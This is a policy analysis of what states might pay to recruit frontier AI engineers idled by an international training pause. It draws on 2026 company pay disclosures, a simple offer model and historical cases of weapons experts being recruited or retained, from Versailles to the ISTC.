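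Companies hire many of the strongest authors away from universities. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer scientists to document a large shift of AI talent to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences helped predict who would move. Researchers at these firms may publish less or stop, and those who stop drop out of any count based on papers. Google employed more NeurIPS authors than any other institution in 2022, and Peking University employed the most in 2025. Researchers may have moved, or Google may have let fewer of its staff publish, and the conference data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

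The few figures from inside the companies vary widely. About 35% of researchers at American AI institutions are Chinese, according to the Economist analysis in VnEconomy. But 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) reports that only 15% of GPT-5 contributors had a degree from a Chinese university, while a leaked list suggested that half of the first staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. If the GPT-5 share applies to the 470 people OpenAI credited, about 70 of them have a Chinese degree. A Chinese recruiter relying on personal ties would find many more promising candidates at Meta than at OpenAI, relative to the size of the team.

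Credit lists are a better source than conference papers for tracking frontier AI engineers, because they name people who worked on a particular model. Johnston and Zegart used DeepSeek's lists this way. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) reported the first round, which had 223 names. Comparing a company's lists from one model to the next would show who was no longer listed, but not where they had gone. During a pause, there would be no new frontier models and so no new lists.

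## What would it cost a state to hire an idled engineer?

Good jobs seem to have moved more AI researchers than government awards have, so a state that wants to hire an idled engineer has to start from what the engineer's job at home pays. Frontier companies used to keep most pay information private, but Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to publish much more of it before listing on Nasdaq in November 2026.

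### Pay at the leading companies

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff in the third quarter of 2026 (Hale 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). That is over $322,000 per person for the quarter, or about $1.3 million a year. Roughly $1.1 billion of the total was stock. The rest, for salaries and benefits, comes to about $460,000 a year per person.

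These costs are higher than what employees take home, because they come before tax and include shares that staff may not be able to sell yet. But they leave out Anthropic's restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive after staying for a set time. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026), Anthropic had not yet counted these awards because they depended on the listing. At the end of June, it still had $23.7 billion of this expense to record over an average of about 2.1 years. Divided evenly among employees, that would add around $2 million a year for each.

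OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts this at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before going public. OpenAI's published base salaries run from $250,000 to $445,000, according to World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*, so salary and stock together come to somewhat under $2 million. The stock average includes office staff, so a senior training engineer probably earns more.

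A one-time Qiming bonus of $420,000 to $700,000 equals four to six and a half months of Anthropic's average cost per employee. The recruit also gets a salary from a Chinese employer, so the state doesn't have to match American pay by itself.

### How close is Chinese pay?

Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of NeurIPS authors, calls pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). That is clearly true for a few people. The best annual packages in China have reached 20 million yuan, or $2.78 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). ByteDance's package for Guo Daya, a core contributor at DeepSeek, was reportedly worth hundreds of millions of yuan, according to South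 Korean reporter 최's *보수 상한철폐" 中 빅테크, AI 인재 확보 사활 평균 월급 2500만 원* (2026).

The gap is wide for almost everyone else. The article on ByteDance's hire puts the average pay of AI scientists and technical leads in China in early 2026 at 132,796 yuan a month, or about $230,000 a year. MiniMax, a Chinese model company listed in Hong Kong, spent an average of about $203,000 per employee in 2025. Max Xiao, a Chinese recruiter interviewed in Ginger River Review's *What China's AI Talent Market Is Paying For*, says some new PhDs get packages of 3 million yuan ($445,000), though generally not all in cash, while the great majority still earn 300,000 to 500,000 yuan in cash. Chinese AI and chip companies have also begun giving engineers shares to retain them, as Stan notes, which may narrow the gap.

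World Journal, summarizing reporting by Rest of World, describes the pay gap as the main obstacle when Chinese companies recruit from American laboratories. But it also cites a person familiar with Seed, ByteDance's model team, who says the team will try to beat a researcher's offers from OpenAI and Anthropic by 50%. Both can be true if Chinese companies pay Silicon Valley salaries to the few people they want most and much less to other staff. A state seeking 50 experienced engineers could rely on those companies to pay competitively, but it would have more trouble recruiting 500.

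| Employer or program | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | About $1.3 million a year | Average cost per employee, before restricted stock units |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1.5 million | Average stock pay only |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $203,000 | Average pay per employee |
| Best packages in China, 2026 | $2.78 million a year | Salary, bonus and shares |
| Qiming | $420,000 to $700,000, once | Signing bonus |
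| Canada's Global Impact+ | Just under C$1 million a year | The researcher's whole program |

### A simple model of the lowest acceptable offer

An engineer's lowest acceptable offer can be written as a sum:

lowest acceptable offer = home pay + cost of moving + expected legal and reputational cost − value the engineer puts on the work abroad

Home pay is what the best job available at home would pay over the next year, including shares that would vest (become the employee's to keep). The cost of moving includes the disruption to the engineer's family as well as moving expenses. The legal term is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 10% chance of a prosecution that the engineer would pay $20 million to avoid counts as $2 million. The last term is the pay that the engineer would give up to do the work abroad.

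The figures below are illustrative and cover the first year, in millions of dollars. Only the home pay figures have much support in the published data.

| Case | Home pay | Moving | Legal and reputational cost | Value of the work | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a pause | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Pause that cuts home pay | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The same, with criminal penalties for prohibited research | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
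| Pause, but shares keep their value | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Penalties, and shares keep their value | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Pause that cuts home pay, permitted work abroad | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Before a pause, the state and the new employer together would have to offer $2.2 million, at least three times a Qiming bonus. In the second case, during a pause, the engineer's shares are worthless, the company pays only a salary, and the work abroad is worth more to the engineer because nobody at home is allowed to do it. The lowest acceptable offer falls to $0.4 million, less than the smallest typical Qiming bonus, so the bonus alone would be enough.

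Home pay accounts for $1.5 million of the $1.8 million fall. A one-dollar change in any term changes the answer by one dollar, so the term that could plausibly change most matters most. If each estimate in the second case were wrong by half, the errors in home pay and the value of the work would each change the answer by $0.25 million, the error in moving costs by $0.15 million, and the error in the legal term by only $0.05 million. With criminal penalties, an error of half in the legal term would change the answer by $1 million, more than the other three errors combined.

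Even a small chance of penalties would matter. A $700,000 bonus would no longer be enough by itself once the expected legal cost passed $0.4 million, which is a 2% chance of the $20 million harm. But a Chinese company paying its best salary of $2.78 million could still afford the engineer at $2.3 million. Penalties of this size would therefore defeat a program that offered only an award, but not one that worked with a rich employer.

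The last row of the table covers a state hiring the engineer for permitted work, such as hospital software. Without penalties, it would have to pay $0.5 million more than a state offering prohibited research, because the engineer finds the permitted work less interesting. With penalties, the prohibited job would cost $1.4 million more to fill than the permitted one. Even modest penalties could make the prohibited job more expensive to fill, if engineers expected them to be enforced.

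The value an engineer places on the work is the hardest term to estimate. In China, the strongest candidates give more weight to computing resources, technical direction and their immediate boss's ability than to salary, according to experts cited in the article on ByteDance's hire. World Journal reports that even senior Meta engineers may accept a more junior post at Anthropic to work on frontier models. Nobody has measured whether people would make the same choice if it meant breaking a ban and leaving the country. Some engineers would support the pause, and for them the value would be negative. An engineer who wanted an extra $1 million to act against their own views would need $1.9 million even without penalties.

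### If the shares keep their value

If engineers' shares held their value through a pause, the lowest acceptable offer would fall only from $2.2 million to $1.9 million. Whether the shares held their value would depend mostly on AI companies' ability to keep earning money from their existing models, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let them sell.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term commitments (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, 2026). A pause would free training chips to serve customers, and no competitor could release a much better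 model. But Anthropic has about $895 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing, and would owe much of this whether or not it could train. Investors presumably paid for future models as well as current ones. The shares would probably fall, perhaps a long way, but keep some value.

Even a steep fall in Anthropic's share price might leave its staff expensive to hire. At the end of September, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. An engineer who left would keep the vested part, so only the other $46 billion or so counts as home pay. Staff also held restricted stock units for 1.03 billion shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026), worth about $85 billion at the listing price of $83. The unvested options and stock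 units together average about $25 million per employee, or around $8 million a year if they all vested over three years, though executives and early employees hold much more than recent recruits.

Anthropic bought back shares from staff and others at $25.91 in April 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, 2026). If a pause cut the share price by 69%, from $83 back to that level, an average employee would still have about $2.7 million of stock vesting each year. With a salary of $0.5 million, pay at home would be $3.2 million, and the lowest offer the employee would accept from a state would be $3.1 million, even without criminal penalties.

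The $0.4 million case therefore describes an engineer whose shares have become almost worthless, or one who has lost the job. Employees who quit or are dismissed normally lose their unvested shares, so layoffs could suddenly make engineers much cheaper to hire even if the share price barely changed. Payments to keep experts at home would raise the same term in the model, and AI companies may already be making similar payments without government involvement.

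Vested wealth also affects what a state would have to pay. An engineer with $20 million in the bank will hardly notice an extra $400,000, so the risk of prison and the appeal of the work would matter far more. In *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, the journalist Kabir (2026) mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year, despite a package reportedly worth over $1 billion. A rich engineer might join a foreign project for an ordinary salary if there were little legal risk, and refuse almost any sum if the risk were serious. Vested shares can take time to turn into cash, though. Anthropic's staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and up to another 35% after the company's 2026 results.

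### A team of 200 and the chips it would need

DeepSeek credited 199 people on DeepSeek-V3, so 200 is a reasonable size for a team that could train a strong model. At the illustrative prices, such a team would cost $80 million for the first year in a pause that cut home pay, $380 million if shares kept their value, $460 million if there were criminal penalties, and $760 million if both were true.

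These totals assume that every engineer has the same price, but some would accept less than others. A state would need only 4% of the roughly 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues estimate work at the leading companies, so it could look for people who had just lost their jobs, had few unvested shares or strongly opposed the pause, and pay them less than the average. But those might not be the engineers with the most useful experience. Competition from other states would also push prices up, because the lowest offer an engineer would accept is only the floor for a negotiation.

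Computing power would usually cost far more than the people. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly six times its personnel cost, although much of that went to serving customers rather than training. The investment firm inter.capital (2026), citing SpaceX's filing, reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for access to SpaceX's Colossus clusters. The $460 million team would cost as much as 11 days of that contract, and the $80 million team about two days.

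An experienced team would save less money on a smaller cluster. At an assumed $50,000 per installed chip, the 35,000 Nvidia chips that G42 or Humain may buy would cost $1.75 billion, or about $36 million a month over four years, before electricity. If the team saved six months of failed experiments on such a cluster, it would save chip time worth about $220 million. That would justify paying $80 million for the team but not $460 million. At the price of the Colossus contract, the team would pay for itself by saving 11 days.

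This calculation ignores what a government might pay to have a capable model sooner, which could be far more than the cost of the chips. But it suggests that the states with the most computing power would gain the most from each engineer and could outbid the others. If a state without chips hired the same 200 people, they could discuss research but not train large models.

### What limits the buyer's gain

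Engineers with only a handful of chips could develop new ideas but could not test them at scale. Scher suggests that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. A state that developed an idea in a small secret laboratory would then risk discovery if it used the idea on its large, declared clusters. To benefit from the engineers' work, it would need a large secret data center or have to stay outside the agreement.

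He also points out that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power limits frontier research. If the shortage is a severe limit, a second hundred engineers would add little, because they would be waiting for the same chips. If it isn't, a good team could make progress with modest resources, and the price of hiring it would be closer to its full worth.

Stealing a model might be cheaper for a state than hiring engineers. Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state, and an intelligence service that copied a finished model and its training code would have less need for the people who made them. But the stolen material might lag behind the frontier and would contain little of what the engineers know about what had failed. A pause would help a state with either approach, since both stolen files and engineers' experience go out of date more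 slowly when nobody is training newer models.

Automation could reduce an engineer's value much further. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These are Anthropic's own figures from a document meant to sell shares, and they measure the amount of code, not the quality of research. Scher expects that once AI systems are capable enough, a secret project would need only computing power.

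So far, automation has not reduced the demand for people. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, while Claude was taking over most of the coding. Engineers may have become more valuable because each could direct much more work. If that held during a pause, a small team of idled engineers with access to a good model could do what once took a much larger team. If companies screened the use of such models for prohibited research, as Scher proposes, a state planning a breakout would need its own copy of a model and enough chips to run it.

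## What happened when earlier weapons engineers lost their work?

Germany's defeats in the two world wars ended the work of its military officers and engineers, and the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 did the same to tens of thousands of scientists. Each time, other states tried to recruit them. After 1991 the United States, Japan and European governments also made retention payments to keep experts in peaceful work where they were. These are the closest precedents for a training pause, although weapons experts differed from frontier AI engineers in their pay, their prospects and the equipment they needed.

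### Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 cut Germany's army to 100,000 men, only 4,000 of them officers, and banned German tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Tens of thousands of trained officers had to find other work. Article 179 was meant to keep them out of foreign armies, and it placed duties on both Germany and the countries that might hire them.

The U.S. State Department's *Recruiting and military training* reproduces and annotates the treaty's articles on military personnel. Germany agreed to send no military missions abroad and to take "appropriate measures" to prevent its nationals from leaving to join or train foreign forces. The Allies promised not to bring Germans into their forces to help with training, or otherwise employ them as military instructors. France could still recruit for its Foreign Legion.

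Other articles of the treaty kept the remaining soldiers in their jobs. Privates enlisted for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five, and the army could release no more than 5% of either group early in any year. The Allies wanted to stop Germany from building a large reserve by rotating many men through a small army. The long terms also kept the most experienced people in the army, but the treaty made no provision for the officers who had lost their posts.

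Many of those officers worked abroad anyway. The State Department's notes list German military missions in China, Argentina, Colombia and El Salvador in 1939. None of these countries had made the Allied promise, because the three Latin American states had been neutral in the war and China had refused to sign the treaty. Some countries that had made the promise broke it. Bolivia signed the treaty, but in the 1920s it employed the German general Hans Kundt to run its army and later hired Ernst Röhm, who went on to lead the Nazi stormtroopers, as an instructor.

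Germany could bring its people home when it wanted to. In 1938 Hitler, who wanted closer ties with Japan, ordered the German advisers out of China, and they left after his government threatened to punish them. (The State Department's list places them there a year later, apparently in error.) German governments in the 1920s had mostly tolerated such work or arranged it themselves.

### German training in the Soviet Union

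The Soviet Union was not a party to the Treaty of Versailles. In the 1920s the Soviet and German armies secretly ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and a poison gas test site. German officers resigned from the army on paper, traveled as civilians and rejoined when they came back. The Lipetsk school operated from 1925 to 1933 and trained more than 100 German fighter pilots.

Germany paid most of the costs. The Soviet Union provided land and secrecy, and in return its officers took part in courses and studied German tanks and aircraft. Germany was paying to keep its own people in practice, as a state planning a breakout might do with its AI engineers, rather than outbidding another state for idle experts.

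The schools stayed open for more than six years after the Manchester Guardian exposed part of the arrangement in December 1926, even though a former chancellor denounced it in the German parliament and the government fell within days. They closed only after Hitler came to power in 1933 and relations with Moscow broke down. In March 1935 Germany openly brought back conscription, with a planned army of 36 divisions.

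German submarine designers could get around the treaty more easily, because Article 179 covered people who served in foreign forces or trained them and did not cover civilian designers. In 1922 German shipyards, with money from the navy, set up a design office in The Hague, in the neutral Netherlands. It designed submarines for Turkey, Finland and Spain, and the Finnish boat became the model for the first submarines Germany built when it rearmed.

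The modern equivalent would be a party to a training pause moving its engineers to a data center in a non-party state. The engineers could travel as quietly as the German pilots did, but the computers would be harder to hide than a few dozen aircraft, because few companies make advanced AI chips and inspectors could trace their sales. Germany also wanted to escape a treaty it had accepted under threat of invasion, whereas a government that had joined a pause because it feared the technology would have less reason to help its engineers get around the rules.

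### Competition for German engineers after 1945

After the Second World War, the victors occupied Germany and could restrict its research directly. In April 1946 the Allied Control Council, their governing body there, banned applied research in fields such as rocket propulsion and nuclear physics. The same governments were already competing to recruit the people who had done that research.

The American program, which became known as Project Paperclip, began in July 1945. By 1959 it had brought more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States to work for the government. The first recruits received short contracts and an allowance in dollars, and the army supported the families they had left in Germany. This was not much by American standards, but an engineer in a ruined country had few other ways to earn a living. President Truman's rules excluded committed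 Nazis, but officials rewrote the files of some people they wanted. Wernher von Braun's rocket team, the best-known group of recruits, later developed the Saturn V.

The American government wanted the engineers' knowledge and wanted to keep it from the Soviet Union. Britain cared more about the second aim. British officials drew up a list of 1,500 Germans to remove from Germany, whether or not they wanted to go. Many had already offered their services to Commonwealth countries, Sweden, Switzerland or Brazil, and would consider working for the Soviet Union only if they could not work in Germany or find a job elsewhere in the West. Of those Britain moved in 1946 and 1947, only 100 chose to work for Britain.

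A training pause could also lead engineers who would rather stay at home to consider an employer they would normally refuse, if it stopped their work and nobody friendly hired them. But most idled AI engineers would still have an employer, savings and a working economy, so few would be as desperate as German engineers were in 1945.

### The Soviet removals of October 1946

At first the Soviet Union made offers too. In July 1945 its officers opened a rocket institute at Bleicherode, close to the American zone, with twelve German employees. The officers attracted more Germans with food, housing, good pay and a promise of work in Germany. Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance specialist from von Braun's team, took a Soviet offer partly because he could stay in Germany with his family.

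In the early hours of 22 October 1946, Soviet soldiers and police rounded up more than 2,500 specialists, including Gröttrup, and put them on trains to the Soviet Union with about 4,000 of their relatives. The specialists received salaries there, but because they had not been free to refuse, their pay is not evidence of what an engineer would accept. The episode does show that a state could get useful work from people it had taken by force.

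The German rocket engineers were most useful in 1945 and 1946, when they greatly shortened the time Soviet engineers needed to understand the V-2 missile and start producing a copy. After 1947 the Soviet program hardly used them. Managers kept them on an island in a lake, away from current projects, and sent most of them home in the early 1950s. German specialists also helped produce uranium and separate its isotopes, although captured uranium may have mattered as much. By the Soviets' own account, the captured uranium saved the bomb project at least a year.

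If AI is similar, a state with capable engineers of its own might need foreign experts for only a year or two. It could pay them a large bonus for a short stay and would have little reason to offer a career. An engineer who accepted would probably become less useful as local colleagues learned, and a government trying to prevent the transfer of knowledge would have little time to act.

Soviet officials also worried about what the Germans would take home, so they kept some nuclear specialists on unclassified work for several years before letting them leave, so that their knowledge would go out of date. This did not always work. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had helped develop gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, left in 1956 without his notes. He rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia, and designs descended from it later spread to several countries. A cooling-off period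 would work better for AI, where methods have been changing every few months, but it would work less well once a pause had slowed that change.

### Argentina hires an aircraft team and a fraud

After the Second World War, Argentine President Juan Perón recruited German engineers. Kurt Tank, who had designed one of Germany's main fighter aircraft, arrived in 1947 and brought dozens of former colleagues. Perón gave him a state factory and a jet program to lead. The team's fighter, the Pulqui II, first flew in 1950, but Argentina never put it into regular production. After a coup removed Perón in 1955, Tank took part of his team to India, where they designed another jet fighter.

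Argentina got a prototype and some trained staff, and India later got an experienced team whose training it had not paid for. Tank seems to have wanted the chance to lead work that was forbidden or unavailable at home, as some AI engineers would in a pause. The team was less valuable in Argentina than it had been in Germany, partly because Argentina's aircraft industry was small and its government ran short of money. A state that hired AI engineers but lacked enough chips could have the same trouble.

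Argentina also hired Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist whom Tank had recommended. Perón paid for a secret laboratory on an island and announced in 1951 that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Argentine scientists who inspected the laboratory the next year found no evidence of fusion. An official without expert advisers could make a similar mistake with an AI engineer who exaggerated their role in building a famous model. The mistake would probably be easier to discover now, because a state with a few hundred chips could ask the candidate to train a small model and compare the result with published ones.

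### How Egypt lost its rocket engineers

Egypt began hiring Germans in the early 1950s. Its most ambitious projects started around 1960, by which time the engineers working on them had been moving from one state to another for 15 years. One project was a jet fighter based on a design by Willy Messerschmitt. The Austrian engineer Ferdinand Brandner, who had learned about large jet engines while working in the Soviet Union after the war, designed its engine. A separate group worked on rockets under Wolfgang Pilz, who had already worked for the French government.

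Some of the rocket group first worked for Egypt part-time. Eugen Sänger advised Egypt while directing a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart, much like the short-term recruits to China's Thousand Talents Plan decades later. The West German government made him stop in 1961. Pilz and others moved to Egypt and continued the work. In July 1962, Egypt test-fired several rockets and displayed more in a Cairo parade.

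Israel responded with threats and violence. Its agents sent letter bombs, one of which badly injured Pilz's secretary. Another bomb killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. Heinz Krug, who ran a company that supplied the project, disappeared in Munich. In 1963 Swiss police arrested two people working for Israel who had threatened the daughter of another engineer, and the scandal embarrassed the Israeli government.

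West Germany had no law that could stop its citizens from working on Egypt's rocket program. Members of its parliament called for one in 1963, but it never passed. Officials and companies offered the engineers jobs at home, where the aerospace industry was growing again. Most of the rocket engineers had left Egypt by the end of 1965. The program still lacked a working guidance system, and Egypt bought missiles from the Soviet Union instead.

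In the model of the lowest acceptable offer, the new jobs raised pay at home, and the violence raised the expected harm from staying in Egypt. Both happened within about two years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the departures. The program's technical failures and Egypt's money troubles would probably have driven some people away as well. Brandner's aircraft team is a rough comparison, because it was not the main target of the violence and stayed until Egypt canceled the fighter in 1969. This is weak evidence that the threats drove others out, because Germany may also have had fewer suitable jobs for aircraft engineers.

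The job offers are easier to imagine in a training pause. Frontier AI engineers could do plenty of permitted work, and their own government could pay for it or encourage companies to. But the Germans got rocketry jobs at home that were similar to their work in Egypt, and a country observing the pause could not offer AI engineers jobs that similar to their previous work.

### How grants kept Soviet weapons scientists at home

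The Soviet Union's collapse affected a much larger group. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, cites estimates that 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists had worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. In late 1992, Russian authorities at a Moscow airport stopped several dozen missile specialists who were leaving to work in North Korea, reportedly for many times their Russian pay.

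The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement in November 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A conflict between President Yeltsin and the Russian parliament delayed it. According to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, the agreement took effect provisionally on 2 March 1994, pending ratification by parliament. The first grants therefore came more than two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Recruiters would probably approach idled AI engineers within days, so a retention scheme that took two years to set up would start too late to compete with many of their offers.

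Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, give an insiders' account of how the grants worked. Scientists proposed a peaceful project through their institute, listing each person's weapons experience, and their own government had to approve it. The center then sent the proposal to the funding governments. American reviewers considered its scientific merit, whether it could help anyone make weapons, and how many weapons scientists it would employ. According to GAO, they rejected a plan for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because it could also carry several warheads.

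The center's board approved projects by consensus. The average project received about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. The center paid tax-free salaries directly into the scientists' personal bank accounts so that their institutes could not keep the money. GAO found that senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day in 2001, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine, where a sister center had opened. The funders could therefore pay scientists five times the average Russian wage at little expense.

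### How many scientists did the center pay?

By 1998 the ISTC had paid for 593 projects involving 21,000 scientists and engineers, according to Alessi and Lehman. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) puts the total at about 74,000 participants by 2012. ISTC's *Fact Sheets* give more than 76,000 by the end of 2017, with $569.4 million paid in research grants. That averages about $7,500 per person over more than 20 years, roughly what Anthropic's average employee costs in two days.

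These totals include junior researchers, technicians and people who had never worked on weapons, so they do not show that the center reached almost every weapons scientist. GAO counted only senior weapons scientists on American-funded projects at the Moscow and Kyiv centers, and found about 9,700 between 1994 and 2000. Of these, 6,500 were working on projects in 2000, which was between 9% and 22% of the estimated senior group. The full share was higher because Japan and the European Union funded other projects.

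Three quarters of the 6,500 spent four and a half months or less on American-funded projects in 2000, and some spent only a few days. The auditors had no right to check what the scientists did for the rest of the year. An assessment published by the National Academies cites an earlier GAO warning that most of the scientists still worked at weapons institutes and might be doing weapons research at the same time. Four biological institutes under Russia's defense ministry never submitted a proposal, so the program could not reach the scientists there.

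The same gap could matter in a pause. A grant that paid an engineer for three months of work on medical AI would not prevent secret work on prohibited research during the other nine months. To be sure what the grant achieved, the funder would have to pay for full-time work or be able to check what the engineer did the rest of the year.

### Would the scientists have worked for hostile states?

Ball and Gerber surveyed Russian scientists to test the effect of Western grants (*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005). A fifth of respondents said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. The survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied and been refused, and 38% had never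 applied.

Overall, 21% of respondents said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12% among people with Western grants and 25% among everyone else. Each group made up half the sample, so the overall figure should be about 18.5%, and the difference is probably due to rounding or missing data. The gap of 13 percentage points between the groups is about four times its standard error in a simple calculation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

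A bigger problem than chance is that scientists who won Western grants were probably better known abroad, better at writing proposals and more hopeful about their careers, all of which could have made them less interested in North Korea even without a grant. Rejected applicants would be a better comparison group because they had at least tried, but the published summary combines them with those who never applied. A 2005 conference abstract under the same title, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, also reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness. That is some evidence that Western grants had an effect beyond the money, perhaps through contact with foreign colleagues, but Russian grants may also have been too small to matter.

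The survey had other limits. Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the sample left out most nuclear weapons designers, the group that worried governments most. The US State Department, which paid for American participation in the ISTC, also paid for the study. Respondents who said they "would consider" moving might not have moved. Scientists who had worked on weapons were neither more nor less willing than the others. A majority of respondents favored controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

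If the grants caused the whole gap, paying 100 scientists changed about 13 answers. At $7,500 per scientist, each changed answer cost about $58,000, which is cheap if even a small share of those people would otherwise have gone. AI engineers would cost far more, and nobody has asked them the question. Researchers could survey a few hundred staff at leading AI companies before a pause began, though some would not answer honestly if their employer might see the results.

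### Few left, and some were not asked

Few Russian weapons experts seem to have sold their knowledge. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) estimates that tens of thousands of weapons scientists had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. He had been the ISTC's first director and so had some interest in the program's success, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that about 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of seeking such weapons.

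Igor Domaradskij, who had directed one of the organization's institutes, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. He made a similar offer to the president of a Russian republic the next year and reportedly received no response. His case shows that some experts stayed home because nobody hired them, so low emigration is weaker evidence than it seems that retention payments worked.

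A few people could still have made a large difference. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert from another country's nuclear weapons program had helped Iran with detonation technology. He had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. If one expert could help that much, a program to keep weapons scientists at home might have retained 99% of them and still failed at its main task.

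Knowledge also left the former Soviet Union without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe "brain drain through training", in which foreign students and specialists came to institutes there to learn. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. An AI engineer could teach a foreign team even more easily, by video call from San Francisco, and a program that counted only departures would miss this teaching.

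GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* testimony to the Senate said that the effect of American aid on scientists' motives was inherently hard to assess. The ISTC never chose at random which institutes to fund, so there was no clean comparison between those it paid and those it refused. A government that set up retention payments for AI engineers could learn more by funding some applicants, chosen at random, a few months earlier than others, although few officials would want to run that experiment with people they feared losing.

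### How the money drifted away from its purpose

After an emergency is over, retention payments can end up going to people who never worked on the weapons in question, as happened in a related program run by the US Energy Department. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of the program's projects, involving about 6,450 scientists. More than half of the scientists had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

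The auditors also doubted the program's claim to have created 2,790 lasting private-sector jobs. The department credited one Russian institute with 350, but its staff said only 160 people had been employed, most of them part-time. A senior Russian official told GAO that his country's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk. The department had no plan for ending the program and was expanding it to Iraq and Libya. The department was also paying for 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without American help.

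Russia ended the ISTC's work there by withdrawing from the agreement, which its parliament had never ratified, and the center moved from Moscow to Astana, Kazakhstan, in 2015. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* attributes the withdrawal partly to the growing power of Russia's security services and the commercial success of its nuclear industry. Russian scientists, who had benefited from the center in the 1990s, no longer had the influence to defend it. Foreign retention payments need the consent of the state where the experts live, which can withdraw it when it becomes richer or more suspicious.

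A training pause might need payments for just as long. Scher and colleagues think their proposed halt could last for decades, during which many of today's engineers would retire and new ones would lack frontier experience. The number of people worth paying would shrink each year, so a scheme could set an end date for each engineer's payments instead of funding institutes, which keep taking on new staff.

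### What the same approach would cost for AI engineers

The table shows the estimated cost of paying each group for full-time work. The Soviet figure assumes 250 days at $22 a day. The AI figures use the estimate of 5,000 technical staff, a critical group of 500, and the illustrative salary and home pay from the model of the lowest acceptable offer.

| Group | People | Payment per person per year | Total per year |
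|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Soviet weapons scientists, at 2001 rates | 30,000 to 75,000 | $5,500 | $165 million to $410 million |
| AI technical staff, salary only | 5,000 | $0.5 million | $2.5 billion |
| AI technical staff, salary and shares | 5,000 | $2.0 million | $10 billion |
| Critical group only, salary and shares | 500 | $2.0 million | $1 billion |

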